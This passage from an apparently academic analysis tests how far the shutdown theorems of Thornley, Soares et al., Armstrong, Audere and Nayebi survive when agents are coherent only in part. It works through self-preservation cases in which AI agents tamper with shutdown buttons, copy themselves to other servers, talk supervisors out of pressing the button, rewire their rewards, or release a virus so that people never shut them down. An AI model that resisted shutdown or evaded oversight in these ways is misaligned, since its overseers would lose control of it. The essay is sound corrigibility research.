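The incoherence makes the agent cause the button press it would otherwise have blocked, which doesn't make it any safer. The agent is also still coherent on the eleven lotteries. These include the life with volcanoes and 3 facts, because the agent expects to choose it, but not the lives with glaciers or rivers that it expects to turn down. So its later incoherence has affected only one of the theorem's content premises, the preference between U and P. The shutdown request in Thorstad's objection can affect the same premise.

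The result depends on whether the agent foresees its own trades. If it doesn't, it still expects 6 facts from staying on, so it chooses Prevent and later loses 3 facts to the trader.

It also depends on how the agent carries out its plans. Rabinowicz discusses Ned McClennen's idea of a *resolute* chooser, who picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it, even when the agent's earlier preferences would favour a change. A resolute agent would refuse every trade, finish with 6 facts, and so choose Prevent at the button. Rabinowicz doubts that rationality requires resoluteness, and that being open to exploitation proves an agent irrational. The restricted theorem doesn't depend on either point, since the agent tampers with its button however it handles the trades.

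The agent might leave the button alone in one case. If it loses exactly 2 facts through the trades, it has 4 facts whether it stays on or shuts down. It is then indifferent between U and P, and the First Theorem doesn't determine what it does. But losing one fact more or less would give it a preference again, so an engineer could hardly rely on this.

### When later choices depend on the button

Resolute choice also raises a difficulty for the first step of the proof, which assumes that U-Prevent, U-Leave and U-Cause differ only in what the agent did at the button. Thornley's definition of a shutdown-influencing state is meant to guarantee this. But the agent's later choices are also part of how its life goes. If they depend on what it did at the button, the three lotteries differ in those choices too, even if nothing in the outside world responds to what it did there.

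Money-pump arguments usually rule out an agent that is coherent about the button and incoherent elsewhere, because they assume *decision-tree separability*, which means that an agent's choice at any point depends only on what lies ahead. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions this assumption but does not defend cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz also allows that a sensible agent may not see its later choices as separable from its earlier resolutions.

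Circular preferences make such dependence more likely. Suppose the agent can pick any of the three topics from a single menu. Whichever one it considers, it prefers another. Rabinowicz calls a cycle *vicious* if no choice from the whole menu is justified, and *benign* if some choice still is. Thornley's link between preference and action forbids picking an option when the agent strictly prefers another available one, so it rules out all three topics whether the cycle is vicious or benign. This is why the restricted theorem assumes the link only at the button. Away from the button, the agent will presumably do something, but its preferences don't determine what it does.

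If the agent picks a topic at random, with the same odds after every button action, the theorem still applies because each U is a lottery over the same three futures. This is the case with twenty lotteries. But if the agent's pick depends on what it has just done, it might take up glaciers after tampering with the button and volcanoes after leaving it alone. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation then doesn't constrain how the agent compares U-Prevent with U-Leave, and the first lemma fails.

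This can change what the agent does. Suppose it has 4 facts if it shuts down now, and it ranks its three actions by the expected number of facts.

| Total facts if it stays on | Prevent | Leave | Cause | The agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 after any action | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.2 | Prevent |
| 3 after any action | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.9 | Cause |
| 6 after Leave, 5 after Prevent or Cause | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.1 | Leave |
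| 6 after Prevent, 5 after Leave or Cause | 5.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | Prevent |

In the third row, the agent prefers staying on to shutting down, regardless of what it did at the button, but it still leaves the button alone. So incoherence elsewhere can keep an agent from tampering if it makes the agent's later life go worse after tampering. In the fourth row, how the agent's later life goes also depends on whether it tampered, but this gives it more reason to tamper than it had before.

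An agent could also end up in either of these rows because it doubts its own rationality. Thorstad notes that some writers, including Ken Binmore, reject backward induction as a principle for choosing over time. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz explain the standard objection, which is that an agent has to trust its future rationality even at points it could reach only by acting irrationally, where it may reasonably expect to act irrationally again. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid this objection in their own series of offers by making every recommended move end the trading. The objection can still apply in a shutdown-influencing state, because an agent that stays on has more choices to make.

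Suppose, then, that the agent expects to lose one fact later if it lapses at the button. If it regards Prevent as the sensible action, it expects 6 facts after Prevent and 5 after anything else, which is the fourth row, where Prevent is best. If it regards Leave as the sensible action and tampering as a lapse, it is in the third row, where Leave is best. In both cases, the action it regards as sensible is best because it regards it that way. This looks hopeful, because training might be able to instil the second outlook.

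It is fragile, however. Suppose staying on would bring the agent 20 facts and a lapse would still lose it only one. Prevent then scores 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 19 = 17.5 and Leave scores 12, so the agent tampers, even though it regards tampering as a lapse. Leave would be the better choice only if the lapse lost the agent more than 7 facts. Thornley sees the same weakness in a trained dislike of tampering.

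### Trying and succeeding

Both versions of the theorem concern what the agent tries to do, whether or not it succeeds. If an agent cuts a cable because it is confident that this will disable its button, the theorem has predicted its choice correctly, even if the cable was a spare and the button still works.

Incoherence could make failures like this more common. In a shutdown-influencing state, tampering takes a single action and the outcome follows at the next timestep, but disabling a real off-switch might take hundreds of steps. An agent with circular preferences about its methods might start copying itself to another server, switch to cutting the cable, then to talking its supervisor out of pressing the button, and then back to copying itself. If it doesn't foresee this, it chooses Prevent and fails. An agent that foresees it no longer believes that trying would make a press less likely,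 so f is not below g and, by Thornley's definition, the agent isn't in a shutdown-influencing state.

Some machines are safe because they lack the abilities they would need to resist shutdown. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, which almost certainly doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't stop them if it did. An agent that was incoherent enough about everything might be safe for a similar reason. But it would probably also be useless, and so wouldn't solve the shutdown problem.

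By contrast, the agent's circular preferences about topics don't make it bad at finding facts about beetles or at cutting cables. If such an agent tries to block the button and fails, that isn't evidence that it lacks the preferences in the theorem, because it might only need better tools to succeed.

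## How much coherence the other shutdown theorems need

The First Theorem assumes that the agent has a preference about whether someone presses its button. Thornley's Second Theorem gives a reason to expect such preferences. It covers agents that satisfy Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, it ranks the same options above X as above Y, and the same options below X as below Y.

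In the proof, completeness rules out a preferential gap, so an agent with no preference between X and Y must be indifferent between them. If it prefers a third lottery, X⁺, to X, then transitivity implies that it also prefers X⁺ to Y, by the same argument from Sen that the First Theorem uses. The other three cases work the same way.

One instance of the theorem therefore involves only X, X⁺ and Y. The agent's preferences among these three must satisfy Transitivity and can't depend on the menu, and Completeness must hold for X and Y. We don't need to assume the agent can compare X⁺ with Y, because the proof derives that comparison. The agent can have gaps in its preferences between all other lotteries.

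### Thirty preferences out of 36

Thornley warns that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will *often* have preferences between long and short lives. Showing this, rather than a single such preference, takes many instances of the theorem. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It may live a short or a long life, and may find from 0 to 5 facts in either. Between two lives of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts.

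Pairing each of the 6 short lives with each of the 6 long ones gives 36 pairs. Suppose the agent had no preference between the short life with 3 facts and the long life with 3 facts, and none between that same short life and the long life with 4 facts. By Completeness it would be indifferent in both cases, and by Transitivity it would be indifferent between the two long lives. But it prefers the one with 4 facts. By the same reasoning, for each short life, the agent can lack a preference between it and at most one long life, and vice versa. So the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs and must have one in at least 30.

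Now suppose the agent is coherent about only three of the short lives. Completeness holds for the 18 pairs that contain one of them, and Transitivity holds among those three lives and the six long ones. The agent can lack a preference in at most 3 of the 18 pairs, so it still has a preference in at least 15. Thornley considers only the fully coherent agent, but the same counting works for any number of lives.

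| Short lives covered | Long lives covered | Pairs | Preferences guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 30 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 15 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The last row is the single instance with three lotteries. In general, the guarantee is the number of pairs minus the number of short lives or long lives, whichever is smaller. Making the agent incoherent about half of the short lives halves the guarantee, but the agent still has preferences in most of the pairs that remain covered. Finer grades raise the proportion. With 100 grades of each kind of life instead of 6, a fully coherent agent would have a preference in at least 9,900 of 10,000 pairs.

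The figure of 15 is a worst case. An agent with only 15 preferences across all 36 pairs is indifferent between each of the three covered short lives and some long life. The other three short lives contain more or fewer facts than these, so the agent would have further preferences unless it also violated Transitivity among the twelve lives.

An agent could instead satisfy Transitivity among all twelve lives and have gaps between some of the short and long ones. A few gaps make little difference, because Transitivity alone limits the indifferent pairs to 6, so each gap lowers the guaranteed 30 preferences by at most one. A single indifference also creates many preferences. If the agent is indifferent between the short and long lives with 3 facts, Transitivity alone gives it a preference in 22 of the other 35 pairs. A transitive agent with no preferences between short and long lives must therefore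 have a gap in all 36 pairs.

Thornley admits that the example is tidier than a real agent. A useful agent only needs to generally prefer more facts to fewer. But if an agent has many preferences between lives of equal length and meets the theorem's conditions on the lives being compared, it will still have many preferences between lives of different lengths.

To get from these preferences to tampering, we also need the First Theorem. Suppose that, across two shutdown-influencing states, the agent is indifferent between the two P lotteries but prefers the second U lottery to the first. If it had no preference between U and P in either state, Completeness for those two pairs and Transitivity among the four lotteries would make it indifferent between the two U lotteries. But it prefers one of them, so it must have a preference between U and P in at least one of the states. If it also meets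 the conditions of the restricted First Theorem there, it will tamper. If there are ten such states and the agent values staying on differently in each, it will tamper in at least nine. So an agent that is coherent about only a handful of situations can still tamper in nearly all of them.

### What a patient agent gives up

In a shutdown-influencing state, the agent can tamper without giving anything up. In practice, tampering takes time and energy that the agent could spend on its goals, and that loss might be enough to deter it. Thornley's Third Theorem is about agents that would tamper despite the loss.

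Thornley represents a life as a list of numbers that record how far the agent achieves its goals at each timestep. The list ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ stands for a life in which the agent scores 6 at timestep 1 and 2 at timestep 2, then shuts down at timestep 3 because someone has pressed the button. Thornley can leave out other details of a life because a condition called Pareto Indifference requires the agent to be indifferent between any two lives with the same numbers and the same time of shutdown.

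The theorem's main premise is *Patience*. Start from a life in which the agent scores i at one timestep and j at a later one, and keep the rest of that life fixed. Patience has two parts:

1. Changing the two scores to i − e and j + ke gives a life that the agent prefers to the original.
2. Changing them to i + e and j − le gives a life that it likes less than the original.

A patient agent gives up e at an earlier timestep to gain k times as much later, and it refuses to gain e at the earlier timestep if it would lose l times as much later. For example, if e = 1 and k and l are both 2, the agent prefers ⟨4, 7, shutdown⟩ to ⟨5, 5, shutdown⟩, and prefers ⟨5, 5, shutdown⟩ to ⟨6, 3, shutdown⟩.

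The proof then introduces a shorter life, ⟨5, shutdown⟩, in which the agent does equally well at timestep 1 but someone presses the button at timestep 2. By Completeness, there are three cases.

| The agent's attitude to ⟨5, 5, shutdown⟩ and ⟨5, shutdown⟩ | What Transitivity implies | What the agent gives up 1 point for |
|---|---|---|
| It prefers the longer life | It prefers ⟨4, 7, shutdown⟩ to ⟨5, shutdown⟩ | Preventing the press at timestep 2 |
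| It prefers the shorter life | It prefers ⟨5, shutdown⟩ to ⟨6, 3, shutdown⟩ | Causing the press at timestep 2 |
| It is indifferent | Both of the above | Either |

This instance uses four lives, and the proof needs Completeness for only one pair of them, ⟨5, 5, shutdown⟩ and ⟨5, shutdown⟩ (in general, the original life and one that matches it until someone presses the button at the later timestep). Patience supplies the other comparisons and Transitivity combines them. If we pick four particular lives, we don't need Pareto Indifference either, because each list then stands for only one life. A gap on that pair blocks this instance of the proof, however patient the agent is. But every set of numbers that satisfies Patience has such a pair, and the agent would need a gap on each of these pairs to avoid the theorem's conclusion altogether.

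Thornley's own example again uses the agent that discovers facts, with larger numbers. Suppose the agent is indifferent between shutting down at once and running for one more timestep in which it finds nothing. It then regards ⟨50, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ as equally good. Suppose it is also patient enough to prefer 101 facts at timestep 2 to 50 facts at timestep 1, so it ranks ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ above ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. By Transitivity, it also ranks ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ above ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It would forgo 50 facts now to avoid shutdown and find 101 later. By the same steps, an agent that would give up 90 facts now for 101 later would forgo 90 facts to avoid shutdown.

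This example involves only three lives and doesn't use Completeness, because Thornley assumes the indifference directly. An agent with a gap between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩ could be equally patient about facts and have no preference between forgoing the 50 facts and shutting down.

The Third Theorem also doesn't establish how the agent will behave. It establishes preferences between lives, and Thornley says only that these *suggest* a willingness to spend resources on the button. The agent's preference would determine its choice if it could pick either life outright, but tampering usually only changes the probability of each. Suppose the agent can spend timestep 1 working, which finds 50 facts and leaves a 90% chance that the button is pressed, or tampering, which finds none and leaves a 10% chance. If it is still running at timestep 2, it finds 101 facts. An agent that maximises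 expected facts will tamper, because tampering gives it 90.9 expected facts and working gives it 60.1. But the Third Theorem doesn't imply that the agent will tamper, because it has no premise about mixtures. We would need to add something like Independence for the lotteries involved.

### When a few choices fit a utility function

Other impossibility results assume an agent that maximises expected utility, which makes it coherent about everything. To restrict that assumption, we have to know what it means to maximise expected utility on just a few lotteries.

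*Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) gives an exact test of whether a finite list of choices between pairs of lotteries fits expected utility. The test treats each outcome's score as an unknown. Each choice then yields a linear inequality, because the chosen lottery must have a higher expected score than the rejected one. The choices fit expected utility exactly when some set of scores satisfies all the inequalities, which a computer can check quickly because they are linear. The inequalities must be strict, because if ties were allowed, giving every outcome the same score would fit any choices.

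Suppose an agent chooses Leave over Prevent and over Cause. The chance of a button press is 10% under Prevent, 50% under Leave and 90% under Cause. Let p be the score of P and u the score of U.

- Choosing Leave over Prevent requires 0.5p + 0.5u > 0.1p + 0.9u, so p > u.
- Choosing Leave over Cause requires 0.5p + 0.5u > 0.9p + 0.1u, so u > p.

No scores satisfy both, so no utility function over P and U fits an agent that strictly prefers leaving its button alone.

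These two choices contain no cycle, and they don't violate Independence as long as the agent never has to choose between Prevent and Cause. Independence links a pair of lotteries to the pair made by mixing each of them with the same third lottery. Moving from Prevent to Leave shifts 40% of the probability from U to P, and so does moving from Leave to Cause, but neither pair can be made from the other by such mixing, so Independence doesn't link the two choices. Lim and Strzalecki find the same gap in Allais' paradox, where the two usual choices satisfy the standard conditions on the lotteries people compare, yet no utility function fits them.

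For two choices, they strengthen the condition so that the agent must choose the same way whenever two pairs of lotteries differ in the same direction, even if neither pair is a diluted version of the other. An agent that prefers Leave to Prevent would then have to prefer Cause to Leave. For longer lists, they use a test that Peter Fishburn published in 1975. For each choice, the test subtracts the probabilities in the rejected lottery from those in the chosen one. The choices fit expected utility exactly when no weighted average of these differences is zero. In the button example, choosing Leave over Prevent gives a difference of +0.4 for P and −0.4 for U, and choosing Leave over Cause gives −0.4 for P and +0.4 for U. The plain average of the two is zero, so the agent's choices don't fit expected utility.

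We can therefore restrict coherence to a few lotteries in two ways. We can require each condition to hold for those lotteries, or we can make the stronger requirement that some utility function fit the agent's choices among them. Thornley's theorems need only the first.

The result also depends on what we count as an outcome. If we count lives with and without tampering as different outcomes, the button example has six unknown scores instead of two. Scoring both lives after Leave at 1 and the other four at 0 solves the inequalities. This agent dislikes tampering, so it violates the content premise of Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, but its preferences have no defect in form.

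On other sets of lotteries, *any* choices fit a utility function. Lim and Strzalecki prove that this happens with probability one if an experimenter draws the outcomes at random from a continuous range. They illustrate the point with choices13k, the largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries. None of its 4,741 participants could have violated expected utility on the questions they answered, whatever they chose. Coherence on a few unrelated lotteries is therefore no achievement. The lotteries at a shutdown button constrain an agent because they mix the same few lives in different proportions. (The agent needn't have ranked every pair. Coletti, Petturiti and Vantaggi (2015), in *Rationality Principles for Preferences on Belief Functions*, give conditions for a utility function to represent a partial ranking of a more general kind of lottery.)

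### The threshold for the shutdown reward

Soares and colleagues found that an agent will pay to prevent the press if its reward for shutting down is below some threshold. Theorem 1 of *Corrigibility* puts this threshold at

score if the agent interferes and nobody presses − (chance of no press if it doesn't interfere × cost of interfering) ÷ (reduction in the chance of a press).

In the earlier example, the agent could give up 1 of its 10 points to cut the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, so the threshold is 9 − (0.5 × 1) ÷ 0.4 = 7.75. The reward of 7 was below it. Theorem 2 in the same paper covers paying to cause the press, for which the example's threshold is 10.25.

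The proof makes one comparison, between the expected utilities of two actions. We can't restrict the theorem to those two lotteries, because either choice between them fits some utility function. The scores of 10, 9 and 7 also represent how the agent compares other lotteries, and we have to keep those comparisons.

The three outcomes are Full (10 points), Reduced (9 points) and Off (7 points, the shutdown reward). Since two-thirds of 10 plus one-third of 7 is 9, the agent is indifferent between Reduced and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of Full and a one-third chance of Off. We can now rebuild the result without a utility function.

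1. Interfering gives a 90% chance of Reduced and a 10% chance of Off.
2. Suppose that replacing Reduced by the lottery it is tied with makes no difference to the agent, as with the swaps in the First Theorem. Interfering is then as good as a 60% chance of Full and a 40% chance of Off.
3. Leaving the button alone gives a 50% chance of each. The agent prefers Full to Off, so by Better Chances it prefers the 60% chance of Full.
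4. By Transitivity, it prefers to interfere.

This derivation isn't in *Corrigibility*. It uses seven lotteries: the three outcomes, the lottery tied with Reduced, the 60–40 lottery and the two actions. The agent doesn't need a utility function over anything else, and its preferences outside these seven can be circular or incomplete. The restricted result also covers tampering that requires the agent to give something up, which the First Theorem does not.

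With any reward between the two thresholds, from 7.75 to 10.25, the agent has no incentive to interfere in either way, even though it maximises expected utility everywhere. Soares and colleagues suggest a reward equal to the most the agent could score if nobody pressed the button, which is 10 here. They also warn that the reward has to be closer to that value when manipulation loses the agent fewer points. If interfering lost it 0.1 points instead of 1, the range would shrink to 9.775–10.025. The narrower the range, the more accurately an engineer would have to estimate the agent's prospects, which change as it works.

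### Indifference and bets on shutdown

Soares and colleagues examine a correction, devised by Armstrong, that is meant to keep the agent indifferent to the button as its prospects change. If someone presses the button, the agent receives a bonus or penalty that makes its expected score equal to what it would have expected had nobody pressed. They prove that such an agent won't accept any loss in its ordinary score, conditional on no press, to make a press more or less likely.

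They then find two faults. The agent won't give up any of its score to make sure that machines it builds obey the button, and it can have a reason to press the button itself. Suppose it will score 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. Building a small arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, so the agent builds it. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, and the correction gives the agent the same score whether or not the button is pressed.

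Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, shows that faults of this sort aren't limited to Armstrong's correction. The proof concerns two conditions on an agent that has a goal and is meant to be indifferent to some event, such as shutdown.

- *Sane pure bets*: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility.
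- *Weak indifference*: if one action has higher expected utility than another given that the event happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

The second condition stops the agent from paying to change the event's probability. In Audere's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should not care who wins. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either winner. The courier argues for pacifism so persuasively that the country he visits will probably surrender, and he charges 0.1 to carry a bet against that country.

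| Courier's destination and bet | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland, on Northland (NN) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland, on Southland (NS) | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland, on Southland (SS) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland, on Northland (SN) | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer NS to NN, since the odds of the war are the same and NS has higher expected utility. Weak indifference requires it to prefer SS to NS, since SS is better whoever wins. Sane pure bets then requires it to prefer SN to SS, and weak indifference requires it to prefer NN to SN, which makes its preferences cyclic.

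A reader's comment applies the example to shutdown. Sending the courier to Northland becomes acting in a way that looks dangerous and will probably get the agent switched off. Betting on Northland becomes starting large projects that produce results only if the agent keeps running, and betting on Southland becomes doing cautious work that people can interrupt at any time.

The proof makes four comparisons among the four lotteries in its proof set. Its only structural premise is that the agent's preferences don't form a cycle across these comparisons, which is weaker than Transitivity. An agent with no cycles among these lotteries still can't satisfy both conditions on them, even if its preferences about everything else are incoherent, so the restricted version of the theorem holds without changes.

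Audere also derives weak indifference from sane pure bets and a simpler condition, under which the agent is indifferent between two actions that are equally good if the event happens and equally good if it doesn't. For each comparison, the derivation needs an extra action that has the payoffs of one action and the probabilities of the other, much like Low-risk Leave in the First Theorem. The proof therefore uses six lotteries instead of four, and it needs Transitivity to combine a preference with an indifference.

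According to Audere, the result also covers any utility function that gives at least two outcomes different values, because we can always construct four options with this pattern. But the agent may never face those options, and it might satisfy both conditions on every menu it meets in practice. The proof shows only that it would fail at least one condition on some possible menu.

Agents with Armstrong's correction satisfy the simpler indifference condition, so they have to give up sane pure bets. Audere describes how such an agent would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million paperclips if somebody does, even if a press is very likely. The bet could stay in a sealed container until long after the button has stopped mattering.

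However, violating sane pure bets isn't always a fault. Another part of the same comment describes an AI whose task is to raise human intelligence. It could run careful studies, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence quickly and also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. The chance that the button is pressed is close to zero either way. If the two chances are exactly equal, an agent that satisfies sane pure bets prefers the virus, because it achieves more of the goal. We would want a corrigible agent to violate the condition here. Both of Audere's conditions are content premises, and this objection is to their content.

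### A single reward

Nayebi (2025) presents a broader impossibility result in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. Proposition 1 covers agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward, where a reward one timestep later counts for γ times as much, with γ between 0 and 1. It states that no such reward can meet all five requirements in *Corrigibility* across every environment with three features. First, the agent has an action OFF, which shuts it down and brings zero reward from then on. Second, it has an action REWIRE, which replaces all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. Third, some states that people regard as catastrophic carry a positive reward.

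The proof has a part for each feature. If continuing is worth more than zero, the agent doesn't choose OFF. It chooses REWIRE whenever it can. With γ = 0.9, a largest genuine reward of 1 and a constant of 3, rewiring is worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30, while never rewiring is worth at most 10. Last, Nayebi adds a state that gives a reward of half the constant and can be reached only through a catastrophe, so the best plan goes through the catastrophe. This presumably applies where REWIRE isn't available, since rewiring would give twice that reward.

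A version of this theorem that assumes less coherence also holds. The part about OFF only requires the agent to compare shutting down with carrying on in one situation. The part about REWIRE requires it to prefer rewiring to each of its other actions, but it need not rank those others consistently. Nayebi notes that the argument depends only on the rewards that follow OFF or REWIRE, and uses this to extend the result to environments in which the whole history matters. For the same reason, we can ignore the agent's preferences about anything else.

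The restriction needs one change, which is to use the value the agent actually expects from carrying on. Nayebi calculates this value as if the agent will act optimally from then on, but an agent that is incoherent elsewhere may not. If it foresees this, it values carrying on less, as the beetle agent did when it expected to lose facts to a trader.

Even with that change, the proposition shows less about tampering than the other theorems do. OFF is one of the agent's own actions, and declining to take it is different from stopping someone else from switching the agent off. An agent that never tampered with its button would also decline to choose OFF whenever it had useful work to do. REWIRE is a more serious threat, but it threatens the reward rather than the button.

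Nayebi's remedy is to replace the single reward with five scores. They reward, in order of priority, waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding lasting side effects and doing the task. Nayebi proves that an agent with suitable weights on these scores always waits for approval in a one-round game. But the agent maximises the expected sum of the weighted scores, so it still has a single utility function and is coherent about every lottery. It waits because waiting earns +1 on the most heavily weighted score, while acting without approval or switching itself off earns −1. The agent therefore escapes Proposition 1 because of what it values, not because it is incoherent.

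*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further and gives the shutdown instruction infinite priority, so that obeying it should outweigh any amount of success at other tasks. It argues that an agent with ordinary additive utility can't be both useful and shutdownable unless its preference about shutting down depends on what its user has told it to do. An agent with this priority violates Continuity, because no chance of finishing its task, however high, makes up for the slightest added risk of disobeying.

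None of Thornley's three theorems assumes Continuity, so they still apply to an agent with infinite priorities. If the agent leaves its button alone, it does so because it minds evading an instruction, which is the content premise that Thorstad disputes.

On a finite set of lotteries, an agent that gives its top priority infinite weight makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser that gives it a large enough finite weight. Whenever the top priority decides a choice, it does so by some margin. Because there are finitely many choices, one of these margins is the smallest, and a large enough weight makes even that margin outweigh every difference in the lower priorities. Someone who could examine only the agent's choices at its button couldn't tell it from an expected-utility maximiser that cares a great deal about obeying.

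## An agent coherent elsewhere and incoherent about the button

When a premise of a theorem is false, the proof no longer supports the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Take the beetle agent, again with 4 facts if it shuts down now, 6 if it stays on, and the usual chances that the button is pressed. It prefers Prevent to both of its other actions. Suppose it now prefers Cause to Leave, even though it prefers Leave to High-risk Leave and is indifferent between High-risk Leave and Cause. This violates Transitivity at the button, so the First Theorem no longer applies, but the agent still chooses Prevent.

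For each premise, Thornley asks whether we could train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. In the 2024 paper, he quickly surveys the premises and finds none for which both answers are clearly yes. But he mostly considers agents that violate a premise in general. An agent that violates a premise only in its choices about the button could still get the usefulness that comes from satisfying it elsewhere, at least if the incoherence doesn't spread.

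### Circular preferences among the three actions

Suppose the agent prefers Prevent to Leave, Leave to Cause, and Cause to Prevent. We would expect the first two preferences from an agent that wants to stay on. The third violates Transitivity but needn't violate any other condition on the agent's preferences. The agent can still prefer Low-risk Leave to High-risk Leave, as Better Chances requires, and be indifferent between Low-risk Leave and Prevent and between High-risk Leave and Cause. It just doesn't combine these into a preference for Prevent over Cause.

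As with the cycle of research topics, whichever action the agent picks, it strictly prefers another. It could decide by pairwise elimination, where it compares two actions, drops the loser, and compares the winner with the remaining action.

| First comparison | Winner | Second comparison | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent and Leave | Prevent | Prevent and Cause | Cause |
| Leave and Cause | Leave | Leave and Prevent | Prevent |
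| Cause and Prevent | Cause | Cause and Leave | Leave |

The agent always ends up choosing the action that was not in the first comparison. If engineers controlled the order, they could have the agent compare Cause with Prevent first, and it would then leave the button alone. But Leave is what happens if the agent does nothing, so the agent will probably start with Leave and compare an alternative with it, in which case it ends up tampering with the button. And if it sees no way to cause a press, it compares only Prevent with Leave and chooses Prevent.

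A different violation of Transitivity does keep the agent away from its button. Suppose the agent prefers Leave to both Prevent and Cause, while its other preferences among the eleven lotteries stay as they were. It is indifferent between Prevent and Low-risk Leave, and it prefers Low-risk Leave to Leave, so Transitivity requires it to prefer Prevent to Leave. It instead prefers Leave to Prevent, and it chooses Leave.

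Thornley's doubt about Transitivity extends to Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, but that condition has a counterexample too. Suppose the agent scores the eleven lotteries by their expected number of facts, but subtracts 1 point from Prevent. Prevent scores 4.8, Leave 5 and Cause 4.2, so the agent chooses Leave. It scores P-Prevent the same as P-Leave and U-Prevent the same as U-Leave, so it doesn't mind having tampered once the outcome is certain. It violates only Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, because it ranks Low-risk Leave above Prevent.

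In both examples, though, the agent leaves the button alone because we gave it a preference for Leave over Prevent, and the incoherence is a by-product. Someone training such an agent would presumably reward it for leaving the button alone, which is also how they would train an agent to dislike tampering.

### Making shutdown as good as staying on

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it has turned against people. A clever AI would take control of the detonator first. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do so.

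This is the aim of Armstrong's correction, which works as follows:

corrected score of shutting down = ordinary score of shutting down − expected score if somebody presses + expected score if nobody presses.

For the beetle agent, this is 4 − 4 + 6 = 6, so Prevent, Leave and Cause all score 6. If the agent later comes to expect 10 facts from staying on, shutting down becomes worth 10 as well. A fixed shutdown reward wouldn't rise to match. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent, wins the lottery, and then has a reason to prevent its shutdown.

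*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a possible setup in which a physical button sends a signal along a wire, and a chance event either lets the signal through or blocks it. The agent values the two outcomes equally. Engineers make blocking extremely unlikely, so the button almost always works, yet the agent plans as if the signal never got through. It can do this without any false beliefs, which matters to Armstrong because false beliefs could have unpredictable effects in a very capable system. The agent also has no reason to protect the button, and might take it apart if it needed the materials.

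Thornley classes Armstrong's proposal as a violation of Option Set Independence, without giving an example. Suppose the agent compares shutting down now with another life, Z, in which it is certain to find 8 facts. If staying on would bring 6 facts, shutting down is also worth 6, so the agent prefers Z. If staying on would bring 10, shutting down is worth 10, so the agent prefers shutting down. Its preference reverses because the alternative to shutting down has changed, even though Z and the life that ends now are the same in both cases.

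But we can also describe the agent as fully coherent. In Armstrong's 2010 paper, the correction is part of a fixed utility function over whole histories of the world, and its size depends on what happened before the chance event. Shutting down when prospects were good and shutting down when they were poor are therefore different histories, and the agent may value them differently. On this description, the agent maximises expected utility and satisfies every structural premise. It escapes the First Theorem because it has no preference between U and P.

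### Where the correction fails

The corrected agent is indifferent among its three actions in a shutdown-influencing state, where they change only the chance of a press. The coin example from *Corrigibility* is different because having the button pressed on tails also changes which futures include a press. The agent gains by having the press occur in the futures where it would otherwise do badly.

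Soares and colleagues point out that the same incentive works in reverse. If people tend to shut the agent down when it gets what it regards as good news, it has a reason to change them so that they stop doing this. An agent that can't reach its button might commit to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people will press the button.

The correction is also why the agent won't give up anything to make its machines obey the button. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines halt when somebody presses the button would lose it 0.1 facts. Say a safe shutdown is worth 4 and a shutdown with the machines still running is worth −100. With safe software, the corrected score of shutting down is 4 − 4 + 5.9 = 5.9. Without it, the score is −100 + 100 + 6 = 6. The agent leaves the safe software out, however bad the resulting shutdown would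 be. (The numbers are invented, but Soares and colleagues prove the general result.)

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a further problem with timing. In a simple version, the compensation equals whatever the agent would expect once people can press the button. The agent may still have a reason to avoid reaching that situation.

Armstrong suggested in 2015 that a small tweak might deal with the objections. Soares and colleagues thought some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem, but they expected the machinery problem to be harder.

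*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) develops the counterfactual idea. Its example is a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns rewards for serving drinks to people who wear one. A human checks only 1% of its decisions. The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns it an expected 0.99 per person, against about 0.50 if it gives them only to people who look old enough. The remedy is to base the reward on whether the person *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID, which the robot can't change by handing out more wristbands.

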